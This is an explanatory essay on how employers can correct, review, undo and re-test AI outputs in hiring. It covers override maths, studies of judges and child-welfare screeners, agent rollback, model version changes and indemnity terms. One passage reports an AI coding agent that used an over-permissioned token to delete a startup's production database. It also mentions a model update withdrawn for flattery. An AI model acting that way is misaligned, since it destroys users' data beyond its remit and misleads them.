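If labeling a person a gorilla is a million times as bad as a correct gorilla label is useful, showing the label is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in a million gorilla labels are applied to people. To show this with 95% confidence, Google would need about three million gorilla labels in a row without such a mistake. Permanently suppressing an output can therefore be sensible when it is rarely useful and occasionally very harmful.

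### When the employer can simply delete

Deletion is enough when readers don't need the missing information and won't draw a false conclusion from its absence. Four possible outputs from the recruitment tool show the difference:

| Wrong output | What the recruiter sees after deletion | What the employer should do |
|---|---|---|
| An older applicant is "probably slow to learn new software" | A summary without the remark | Delete it, and check whether the same prejudice affected the score |
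| A wrong date of birth | A summary without a date of birth | Delete it, because the recruiter does not need the date |
| "No payroll experience." for Reyes | A summary that doesn't mention payroll | Replace it with her six years of payroll work |
| A score of 41 for Reyes | A blank where other applicants have a score | Mark it as rejected and have a recruiter assess the CV |

A blank score could hurt Reyes if the employer's software sorts applicants by score and puts those without one last, so the employer has to make sure a recruiter still sees her CV.

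When the employer knows that a statement is doubtful but not what the truth is, it should leave a visible gap, such as "Payroll experience: not confirmed, see CV", so that the recruiter knows to check. Neither Google Photos nor ChatGPT's name filter did this. An empty Google Photos search looks the same whether the pictures don't exist or Google has blocked the word, and ChatGPT's error message did not mention a filter.

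Legal duties can also depend on how the information will be used. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that British Columbia's privacy act requires an organisation to make reasonable efforts to ensure that personal information is accurate and complete if it is likely to use the information for a decision about the person or pass it to another organisation. A summary that helps to decide who gets an interview fits the first condition well. Deleting the sentence about Reyes would make her summary accurate but leave it incomplete.

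Under the GDPR, the employer would normally be responsible for the accuracy of the summaries it keeps, whether or not the supplier can change the model. If Reyes asked for a correction, the employer could rewrite the sentence in its own files within minutes. Article 19 would also require it to tell anyone it had disclosed the old summary to, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. The employer could probably keep the original as a record of what the tool produced, as long as it clearly marked the text as wrong and kept it away from the people choosing whom to interview.

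## Do human reviewers override the right outputs?

Many of the corrections described so far end with a recruiter comparing the output with the CV and deciding whether to keep it. As with a corrector model, her review improves the results only if she fixes more outputs than she spoils.

### When review adds mistakes

Suppose the tool recommends inviting or rejecting each applicant, and a share e of its recommendations are wrong. Reviewers fix a share d of the wrong ones and spoil a share w of the right ones. The error rate after review is

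e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

The first term covers the mistakes that reviewers miss, and the second covers the mistakes they add. If the tool's error rate (e) is 5%, it gets 50 of every 1,000 recommendations wrong. If reviewers catch 50% of those mistakes (d) and wrongly override 3% of the right recommendations (w), they fix 25 mistakes but add an average of 28.5, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.35%.

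Review breaks even when the fixes equal the new mistakes, that is, when ed = (1 − e)w. Therefore

w = ed / (1 − e) = 0.025 / 0.95 ≈ 2.6%

Overrides help only if more than half of them are right, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a good applicant is four times as bad as wasting an interview, as in the earlier example, an override that invites someone needs only a more than 20% chance of being right, while one that rejects someone needs more than 80%.

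The table gives the break-even point for other error rates, assuming that reviewers always catch half of the wrong outputs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of right outputs that reviewers can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 31% (90 of 288) | 23% |

The last row shows the 288 summaries that the filter flagged in the earlier example. If recruiters check only those, with d at 50% and w at 3%, about 61 of the 10,000 summaries end up wrong, compared with 100 before review. If they check all 10,000 at the same rates, about 347 end up wrong. Real recruiters would probably be more suspicious of flagged summaries, which would change both rates, but the difference is large enough that checking only the flagged summaries should still leave fewer errors.

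The number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a recruiter who overrides exactly the wrong outputs leaves no mistakes, while one who overrides 5% of outputs at random raises the error rate to 9.5%.

### Judges who overrule a risk tool

Some of the best evidence on overrides comes from American bail judges, because they decide many similar cases and courts later record which released defendants failed to appear or were rearrested. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A risk tool recommended release or detention, and the judges could overrule it for any reason. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

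A judge may override a tool because she is more lenient than its designers, even if she agrees with the tool about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they estimated it using the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. The tool outperformed 90% of the judges, and nearly 70% of them would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% outperformed the tool. The 2023 paper was not peer-reviewed, but the version Angelova and colleagues later published in a journal gives the same 90% and 10% figures.

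The better and worse judges had similar years of experience, saw defendants who looked similar on paper, and overrode the tool at similar rates. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors in the case report. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. A recruiter might similarly become less willing to hire career changers after one such hire goes badly.

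These results depend partly on the tool. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk tools in criminal courts, including the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received a different tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made about as many mistakes as judges who received none. One analysis found that this tool alone was wrong more often than the judges alone, because it recommended cash bail too readily. Overriding it could easily have improved decisions.

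A 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, also offers some evidence that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. This is closer to the employer's situation, although these managers may also have had vacancies that were harder to fill.

### Screeners who saw the wrong score

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much better at noticing a tool's mistakes. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes received wrong inputs, such as zeros in place of a family's real history, and displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied whether the screeners followed these wrong scores.

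Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, but only around 30% of the others. The tool labeled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. The screeners and their supervisors still decided against investigating 34% of the cases with this label, and 43% of those labeled by mistake.

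The investigations supported the screeners' decisions. In the band from 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners did less well with scores that were too high, which they noticed mainly in the highest band. Most of the scoring errors were small, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could study only past cases.

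De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The screeners had heard the call and could open the county's records, which contained the correct history. They had time to look, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and it remains unclear whether screeners who had always worked with the score would do as well.

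The screeners and judges probably differed largely because their tasks did. A screener could notice that a score didn't fit the family's record, whereas a judge had to predict a defendant's behaviour better than a statistical tool could. Checking Dana Reyes's summary is more like the screeners' task, because the recruiter can open the CV and find the six years of payroll work. Deciding whether Reyes would do the job well requires a prediction, and recruiters may be no better at predicting than most of the judges.

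### Following too readily and overriding needlessly

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available information that contradicts it, and it can take two forms. A recruiter who rejects Reyes because of a score of 41, with the CV open in front of her, commits an error of commission. If she overlooks a missing licence because the applicant scored 85 and the tool flagged nothing, she commits an error of omission.

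The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people stop following a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when its other recommendations are good. In the formula, automation bias lowers d and needless overriding raises w. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, while repeatedly seeing the same mistake reduces reliance. Recruiters who keep correcting "wage administration" might start to distrust the tool's good recommendations about other applicants.

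Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of automation bias among judges. In one study, the influence of the recommendations declined over time. But people may also follow a tool to avoid blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistake if the tool had recommended it. A recruiter faces a similar choice. If she invites someone with a score of 41 and the hire fails, she may have to explain herself, but nobody is likely to ask about a good applicant she rejected on the tool's advice.

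People can also become less willing to follow an AI's advice when an evaluator can see how often they do. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports a July 2025 field experiment in which 450 American freelancers were hired to sort images. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. An HR specialist's evaluation helped to decide who would get a second job at double the pay. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the specialist could see only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when the specialist could also see how often they switched. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

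The workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge them only on expected accuracy, but their worry was still reasonable. When Almog later asked rehired workers to evaluate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. Sorting images is very different from choosing staff, but recruiters whose managers count their overrides might well start overriding good recommendations to look independent.

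### How a recommendation changes the evidence people require

Two reviewers can be equally good at telling applicants apart and still make different mistakes. Signal detection theory separates this ability, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. If H is the share of true cases that the person accepts, F the share of false cases that the person accepts, and Z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

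sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Suppose one recruiter accepts 69% of qualified applicants and 31% of unqualified ones, while another accepts 84% and 50%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1, but the first has a threshold of 0 and the second a threshold of about −0.5. If half of all applicants are qualified, the recruiters are right 69% and 67% of the time, so their accuracy barely reflects the difference in their thresholds.

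In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) measured this threshold in an online experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a theme was present. Some worked alone. Others received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, in some cases with explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

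Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But compared with people working alone, those who received a plain recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower, and those who also received an explanation had one 0.34 lower. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a plain recommendation.

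Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but the baseline threshold was very strict, at 1.16, so a lower one was not necessarily worse. They also conclude that experts are just as susceptible, because participants who knew more about the task did not have different thresholds. But all the participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so this result is weak evidence about experienced recruiters.

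A reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a recruiter starts with even odds that an applicant is qualified, and a gap in the CV lowers the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. The tool gave the applicant a low score because of the same gap. If she treats the score as new evidence of equal strength, the odds fall to 1 to 9, or 10%. With the 20% cut-off from the earlier cost example, she would reject someone she should have invited.

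Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a recommendation helps when most of its information is new to the person. With moderate overlap between what the person and the tool know, a weak tool makes the person's decisions worse, although a strong enough tool can still help. With high overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the tool decide alone. These results assume that people never learn to allow for the overlap. If a recruiter and a tool both rely on the CV, their information overlaps heavily, so a phone call to the applicant might add more than another reading of the CV. Checking a summary for false statements is different, because the recruiter uses the CV to test the tool's claim instead of combining the two.

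### Whether people and AI do better together

A review can help recruiters and still produce worse decisions than the tool would make alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

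Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If results follow a bell curve, the average combination falls at about the 36th percentile of the better party's results.

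The agents may have made mistakes, and the human checks were small. The experiments also varied widely, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed on its own. Still, the two analyses agree, and they cover different studies and mostly different kinds of AI. An employer that compares its recruiters only with their past performance could see an improvement without discovering that their overrides were making the tool's recommendations worse.

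### Does a reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and material about two controversial risk tools. The documents treated human oversight as a safeguard, but according to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective, because an agency can justify buying a flawed tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and the agency and the vendor can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

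Suppose an employer would normally insist on a hiring tool with an error rate of 5%, but accepts one with 10% because recruiters will check the results. If the recruiters correct half of the wrong recommendations and wrongly change 3% of the right ones, the final error rate is 7.7%, which is higher than the 5% the employer would have had with the more accurate tool and no review.

The main counterargument is that reviewers often have information the model lacks. A recruiter may know that a particular company calls its payroll department "wage administration", or she can phone the applicant and ask. The screeners and the best judges show that people can use such information well. Without a reviewer, Reyes could get an interview only if the employer had already written a rule that covered her case.

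But most of the judges also had extra information, and it made their decisions worse. The reply therefore justifies review only where evidence shows that the reviewers use their information well, which is close to Green's position. He proposes keeping human oversight but requiring an agency to show in writing that the tool is suitable and that evidence supports the planned oversight. He also wants the public to be able to review and reject the plan before the agency adopts the tool. Green wrote about governments, and a private employer has no equivalent public process, but it could still test its recruiters before relying on them.

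### What helps reviewers

Reviewers need enough time to open the original record. If the employer can't give them that time for all 10,000 summaries, its recruiters should check the 288 flagged ones against the original records instead of glancing at every summary for a few seconds.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the tool. The screeners often overrode it even when they needed a supervisor's approval, but this requirement may have discouraged some good overrides. The employer could let recruiters override a score on their own and require a short reason, such as "CV lists six years of payroll work under wage administration". It should also ask for a reason when they accept a doubtful score, or accepting will always be easier.

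Independent information matters most when the reviewer sees it before the recommendation. A recruiter could read the CV and record her own view, then open the score and summary. This would take longer, but the score would be less likely to change how much evidence she requires. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' decisions on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient.

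The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, but in Benk and Miller's experiment the largest change in threshold occurred when there was an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, the tool might extract the dates of each job and the recruiter might decide which jobs were relevant. Both of Vaccaro and colleagues' findings are correlations across studies, so the employer would need to test these arrangements itself.

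Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that reviewers have had training and that a stop button exists, but not that anyone notices a wrong output. A practical test can measure whether reviewers notice wrong outputs, but it takes more money and expertise. Langer and colleagues offer no results of their own and suggest combining the two methods.

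The employer could run such a test by mixing summaries with known errors and summaries known to be right into the recruiters' normal work. The summaries with errors would be used to measure d, and the right ones to measure w. The employer should use invented applicants, so that no real person loses an interview because of the test. If recruiters catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the employer knows d to within about ten percentage points. Measuring w takes far more cases. If recruiters spoil 30 of 1,000 right summaries, the true rate could be from about 2% to 4%, so the employer still wouldn't know whether it is above or below the break-even point of 2.6%.

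Override records can supply more cases if they include the raw output, the recruiter's decision and her reason. An auditor should check a random sample of accepted outputs as well as overrides, because the accepted ones contain the mistakes recruiters missed. The auditor should judge each case without knowing what the tool or the recruiter decided. Given Almog's experiment, it would be wise to tell recruiters that the audit measures whether they were right, and to keep their individual override counts from their managers.

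As with recalibration, the employer will have no outcomes for people it never interviews, so it would need to interview a small random sample of the applicants whom recruiters rejected despite high scores. It should be careful about ranking recruiters on the results, because Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge on average, but their estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well any individual judge had done.

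## When does a correction come too late or stop working?

By the time a recruiter overrides Dana Reyes's score, other people may have read it and other software may have acted on it. A standing correction can work for months and then fail because the supplier has replaced the model version.

### Before, during and after display

If the employer holds every summary until a recruiter has checked it, an override can fully replace the text because nobody else has read it, but the check causes delay. If the employer holds only the 288 summaries that the filter flagged in the earlier example, those applicants might wait a day or two longer than the rest.

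Applications that show text while the model is still generating it give up some of this control. By default, Amazon's and Microsoft's services hold back each piece of an answer until their filters have checked it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a faster "asynchronous" mode, which sends each piece to the user immediately and runs the filter in the background. When the filter finds a problem, it can block only the text that follows. This mode doesn't support masking personal details, presumably because they may be on the screen before the filter finds them.

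Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a similar mode that guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The three-sentence summary of Reyes's career in the earlier example is about 85 characters long, so a recruiter could read all of it before the warning arrived. Microsoft recommends that the customer's application then redact the text, which protects later readers but not the first. Text that is flagged late as copied may also fall outside Microsoft's indemnity. The employer would gain nothing from the faster mode, because its recruiters don't read summaries live.

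If the tool passes its output straight to another program, an override in the tool corrects only the tool's own copy.

### One score in three places

Suppose the tool gives Reyes a score of 41 on Monday morning. The employer's software ranks all the applicants, emails a rejection to everyone below 60 and files the scores. On Wednesday a recruiter reads her CV and rejects the score.

| Where the score went | What the employer must reverse | What it can't reverse |
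|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Take Reyes out of the automatic order, have a recruiter assess her CV, and draw up a new shortlist | Interviews that have already taken place |
| Automatic email | Send a correction, reopen her application, and cancel any later messages or deletion date that the rejection set off | Anything she did after reading it, such as accepting another job |
| Stored record | Mark the score as rejected in her file, in exports and reports, and in any search that hides low scorers from future vacancies | Copies that nobody can trace |

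Reversing the ranking also affects other applicants. If the employer interviews the top 50 and Reyes moves into that group, the person in 50th place drops to 51st. If that person has already been invited, the employer should interview 51 people, because withdrawing the invitation would only shift the harm to another applicant.

The employer should keep the raw score of 41 in the data it uses for recalibration, along with whatever it later learns about her ability. If the employer left out every applicant whose CV the tool had misread, low scores would look more reliable than they are.

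*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with long-term memory, recommends linking every external effect to the record that justified it, so that someone who discovers a bad record can list everything it caused. The employer could do this by storing the score's ID with each email and ranking. It could also delay rejection emails by a few days. Applicants lose little if a rejection arrives on Thursday instead of Monday, and an override made on Wednesday would stop the email.

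### When the output is an action

An AI agent's output is often an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context from the outside world. Software can always remove text from the context, but whether it can restore the outside world depends on the action. The paper has four classes, which would look like this in recruitment:

- **Read-only** actions change nothing outside the agent. Opening Reyes's CV is one.
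- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. If the agent moves Reyes from "invited" to "rejected" in the employer's list, a recruiter can move her back before any message goes out. In the paper's notation, an action a is reversible if some action a⁻¹ gives exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id, meaning that doing both leaves everything as it was.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. After a mistaken rejection email, the employer can apologise and invite her.
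- **Irreversible** actions have no adequate remedy, or only one that costs too much. If the agent sent Reyes's CV to her current employer, nobody could make her manager forget that she was looking for another job.

Whether an action can be undone may depend on the tool and on how much time has passed. A deleted file, for example, may be recoverable for only 30 days. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, lets toolmakers label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels don't directly specify which action would undo the effect, who may perform it, what it would cost or how long it stays possible. A customer therefore has to find this out for each tool before letting an agent use it.

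*POLAR* (2026) describes a program that looks for steps that would undo an agent's action before the agent takes it, and rejects actions it rates as too hard to reverse. The tested version checks those steps against the current state and doesn't fully simulate the state after the action, so it could accept undo steps that the action itself would make impossible.

### Approval before the action

The best time to override an action is before it happens. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains how to arrange this in OpenAI's kit for building agents. The programmer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the agent tries to use it, the software records the request and pauses the run. A person or an automated policy approves or rejects the request, and the agent continues from the same point. The application can save a paused run and resume it later, but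 whoever approves the request should check that the facts still hold, since another recruiter may, for example, have filled an interview slot in the meantime.

Automatic checks can also come too late. By default, the JavaScript version of OpenAI's kit starts checking the user's request at the same time as it starts the agent, so the agent may use a tool before a check finds a problem. In a chain of agents, input checks run only for the first agent, and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises programmers to put checks next to the tool that causes the effect.

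Requiring approval works only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions but reject 39% of its plans. Most individual requests are probably harmless, so the 97% on its own is weak evidence that users approve without reading.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

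Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and the article does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands. Still, people plausibly read one plan more carefully than their fiftieth request. The employer could have its agent list a day's rejections together, with a reason beside each name, instead of asking a recruiter to approve them one by one. It should also check whether its staff can switch approval off, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips it.

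### Undoing what an agent has done

If nobody stops an action in time, the customer may still be able to roll it back by undoing the steps taken since an earlier state. *POLAR* traces a common method to a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. The designer divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. Suppose an agent books an interview room, emails an applicant and closes the vacancy. To undo this, the software works backwards, reopening the vacancy, sending a second email and then releasing the room.

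Each compensating action can also fail, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. The agent may lack permission to reopen the vacancy, or the second email may bounce. If a rollback has five independent steps that each work 95% of the time, the whole rollback works only about 77% of the time. It may also be unclear whether the original action took place. An email may have gone out despite an error message, so an agent that tries again may send it twice.

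*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents working at the same time complicate rollback, because undoing one agent's steps may affect another's work. The paper proposes deciding in advance which actions the customer could compensate for, and requiring explicit authorisation for the rest. It acknowledges that current systems fall well short of its rollback design. In the survey *Always-On Agents*, only 27 of the 435 works examined had any rollback mechanism.

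An incident at PocketOS, a car rental software startup, shows why recovery matters. In April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that this caused a 30-hour outage.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, relays the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent tried to fix an unrelated problem with a deletion. It found an access token with the widest possible permissions on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command to Railway's API. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to change their mind about a deletion, but the API deleted the data immediately and offered no way to undo it.

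The backups seemed to be gone too. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

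PocketOS had to wait for its host to restore the database. An employer that lets an agent handle applicants' records should keep a backup under a separate login and give the agent a token that can't delete anything.

### The same cut-off on a new version

Suppose the employer sets a cut-off of 70 for the popular post in the earlier table and invites 175 of the 600 applicants. Before the next round of hiring, the supplier switches to a new model version that scores everyone 5 points higher. If an identical group applied, the cut-off would admit everyone who previously scored at least 65. In the table, 75 people scored from 62 to 69. If they were spread evenly over those scores, about 47 more people would pass, for a total of about 222, even though nobody had changed the cut-off.

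If every score has risen by exactly 5, a cut-off of 75 restores the old list. The employer would also have to replace the constant b in its Platt curve with b − 5a, where a is the multiplier on the score. If a is 0.1 and the employer doesn't make this change, the rise multiplies everyone's estimated odds by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, and an applicant with a 45% chance of being qualified appears to have a 57% chance.

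But a new version is unlikely to raise every score equally. If it counted "wage administration" as payroll experience, it might raise Reyes from 41 to 75 and leave Martin Cole, who has never worked in payroll, at 41. No cut-off could then restore the old order, and the employer shouldn't want to restore it.

Other standing corrections can fail without anyone noticing. The rule that deletes "No payroll experience" does nothing if the new model writes "Has not worked in payroll". The patch for wage administration would keep replacing the new model's answers even if they were better.

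### Evidence that behaviour changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. A customer's software built to take plain code would have stopped working, even if the code itself was no worse. GPT-3.5, however, improved on the prime number test over the same months.

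Changes can also reach customers without a new version name, as later cases show. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT three days after releasing it, because the update had made the model too flattering. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that three infrastructure faults had made some of Claude's answers worse. During the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who requested the same version throughout could still have received worse answers.

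Suppliers can also remove controls. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the API version dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting and returns an error if a request includes one. A customer that used a low temperature would have to find another way to keep its summaries consistent.

### How long a version lasts

Customers can avoid some unexpected model changes by requesting a fixed version, which often has a date in its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A name that ends in "latest" may refer to a different model next month. Even a fixed version is available only until the supplier retires it.

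| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Recent example | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November 2026 |
| Main exception | Safety or compliance concerns can shorten the notice | Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own dates |
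| After the final date | The standard API rejects requests, but some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity | Requests fail |

OpenAI does not seem to apply its six-month minimum to every model. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later, without giving a reason. Anthropic gives shorter notice but also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, that date is exactly one year later.

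Both companies email notices to the customers that use their models directly. In the example, that customer is the supplier of the recruitment tool, so the employer might not hear unless the supplier passed the notice on. If the supplier did nothing, the tool would stop working and everyone would notice. The supplier is more likely to switch to a replacement model before the deadline, and the employer might discover the change only when its interview list grew.

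### What to test after a change

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before switching, which is possible only while the old one still works. An employer with a packaged tool may be unable to choose between versions, but it can resubmit old CVs and compare the results with the raw outputs it kept.

| Correction | What may go wrong | Test to rerun |
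|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | More or fewer people pass | Compare scores, order and each group's selection rate on the same CVs |
| Recalibration | The same score now means a different probability | Rescore past applicants with known outcomes and fit the curve again |
| Word or format rule | The wording no longer matches | Count how often the rule applies, and read summaries that it misses |
| Filter | Fewer summaries are bad, so a larger share of blocks are false | Measure the share of bad summaries and the false-flag rate again |
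| Corrector model | It spoils more good text than it fixes | Count what it fixes and spoils in the new version's summaries |
| Patch for a subgroup | It overrides a better model | Compare the patch with the new model on that subgroup |

The employer can measure a change between versions much more precisely by submitting the same CVs to both than by comparing different applicants. Suppose applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while the change in a single CV's score between versions has a standard deviation of 8. With the same 200 CVs, the employer can measure the average change to within about 1.1 points. Comparing 200 applicants from last month with 200 others from this month would measure it only to within about 3.9 points, and a difference between the two groups could look like a change in the model. The employer should also submit some CVs twice to the old version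 to see how much scores vary by chance.

As in the earlier filter test, a random sample would contain too few bad summaries, so the employer should add CVs that the old version misread, which it can find in its recruiters' past overrides. The employer should keep these test cases in its own files, because suppliers also retire testing services. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for both Evals, its tool for this kind of test, and its store of reusable prompts.

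The test set should include Reyes's CV. If the new version recognises her six years of payroll work and that of other applicants who use the same heading, the employer can remove its patch for wage administration.

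## What do suppliers' contracts allow, require and withdraw?

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms, the customer owns the outputs and can reject or rewrite them. But editing an output can end the output indemnity, which is the supplier's promise to defend the customer and pay if a third party claims the output infringes its rights. The terms also restrict bypassing safeguards and using outputs to train other models.

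An employer that licenses a packaged tool often has no contract with the company that made the model. If the recruitment tool runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI's customer is the recruitment supplier, so OpenAI's promise protects the supplier. The employer gets only what the supplier passes on, which may be nothing. Under the terms for its AI features, IPsoft, a business software company, does not agree to defend customers against infringement claims about outputs, yet customers must follow the terms of third-party providers. The employer could therefore have to obey the model maker's restrictions without getting its protection.

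### A job advert with a new closing date

Suppose the employer also subscribes directly to ChatGPT Enterprise and uses it to draft the advert for the payroll post. One paragraph of the draft closely copies a rival firm's careers page. An HR manager who has never seen that page corrects the closing date and puts the advert on a job board. The rival sues for copyright infringement.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, promise Enterprise customers cover for claims that their use or distribution of an output infringes someone's intellectual property. The cover does not apply if the output was "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" products or services from outside OpenAI. On a literal reading, changing the closing date is enough to end the cover, even though the copied paragraph is exactly as ChatGPT wrote it, because the clause does not require any connection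 between the edit and the infringement.

OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement has a separate indemnity for the service itself. That indemnity excludes claims only "to the extent arising from" causes such as combination with other products. This difference in wording supports the literal reading, because OpenAI evidently knew how to write a narrower exclusion.

The job board is also a problem because it is another company's service. If posting an advert there counts as "combination", the employer would lose cover even without editing the output, and so would almost anyone who used an output. A promise to cover "use or distribution" would then cover very little, which is a good reason to read the exclusion more narrowly. The literal reading is not based on a court ruling. OpenAI's agreement sends customer disputes to binding arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers may never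 learn how an arbitrator read the clause.

Cover also ends if the customer or its staff disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. If ChatGPT had shown a link to the rival's page and the HR manager had ignored it, OpenAI could refuse to pay. Because the feature must be relevant, disabling a filter for violent content should not end the employer's cover for a copied paragraph. The other four exclusions concern infringement the customer should have known about, inputs it had no right to use, trademark claims over use in trade, and content from third-party offerings.

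On the literal reading, typing in a new date modifies the output, but asking ChatGPT to rewrite the advert with the new date produces a new, unmodified output, even if the two adverts are identical. The rewrite may also damage other lines, as in the document-editing experiments described earlier, and it does nothing about the job board. Keeping the original draft and a record of every edit would be more useful, because the employer could then at least show which words came from ChatGPT.

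Standing corrections raise the same problem on a larger scale. A corrector model from a second supplier modifies outputs and combines them with another company's product. Even a filter that leaves outputs unchanged might count as a combination.

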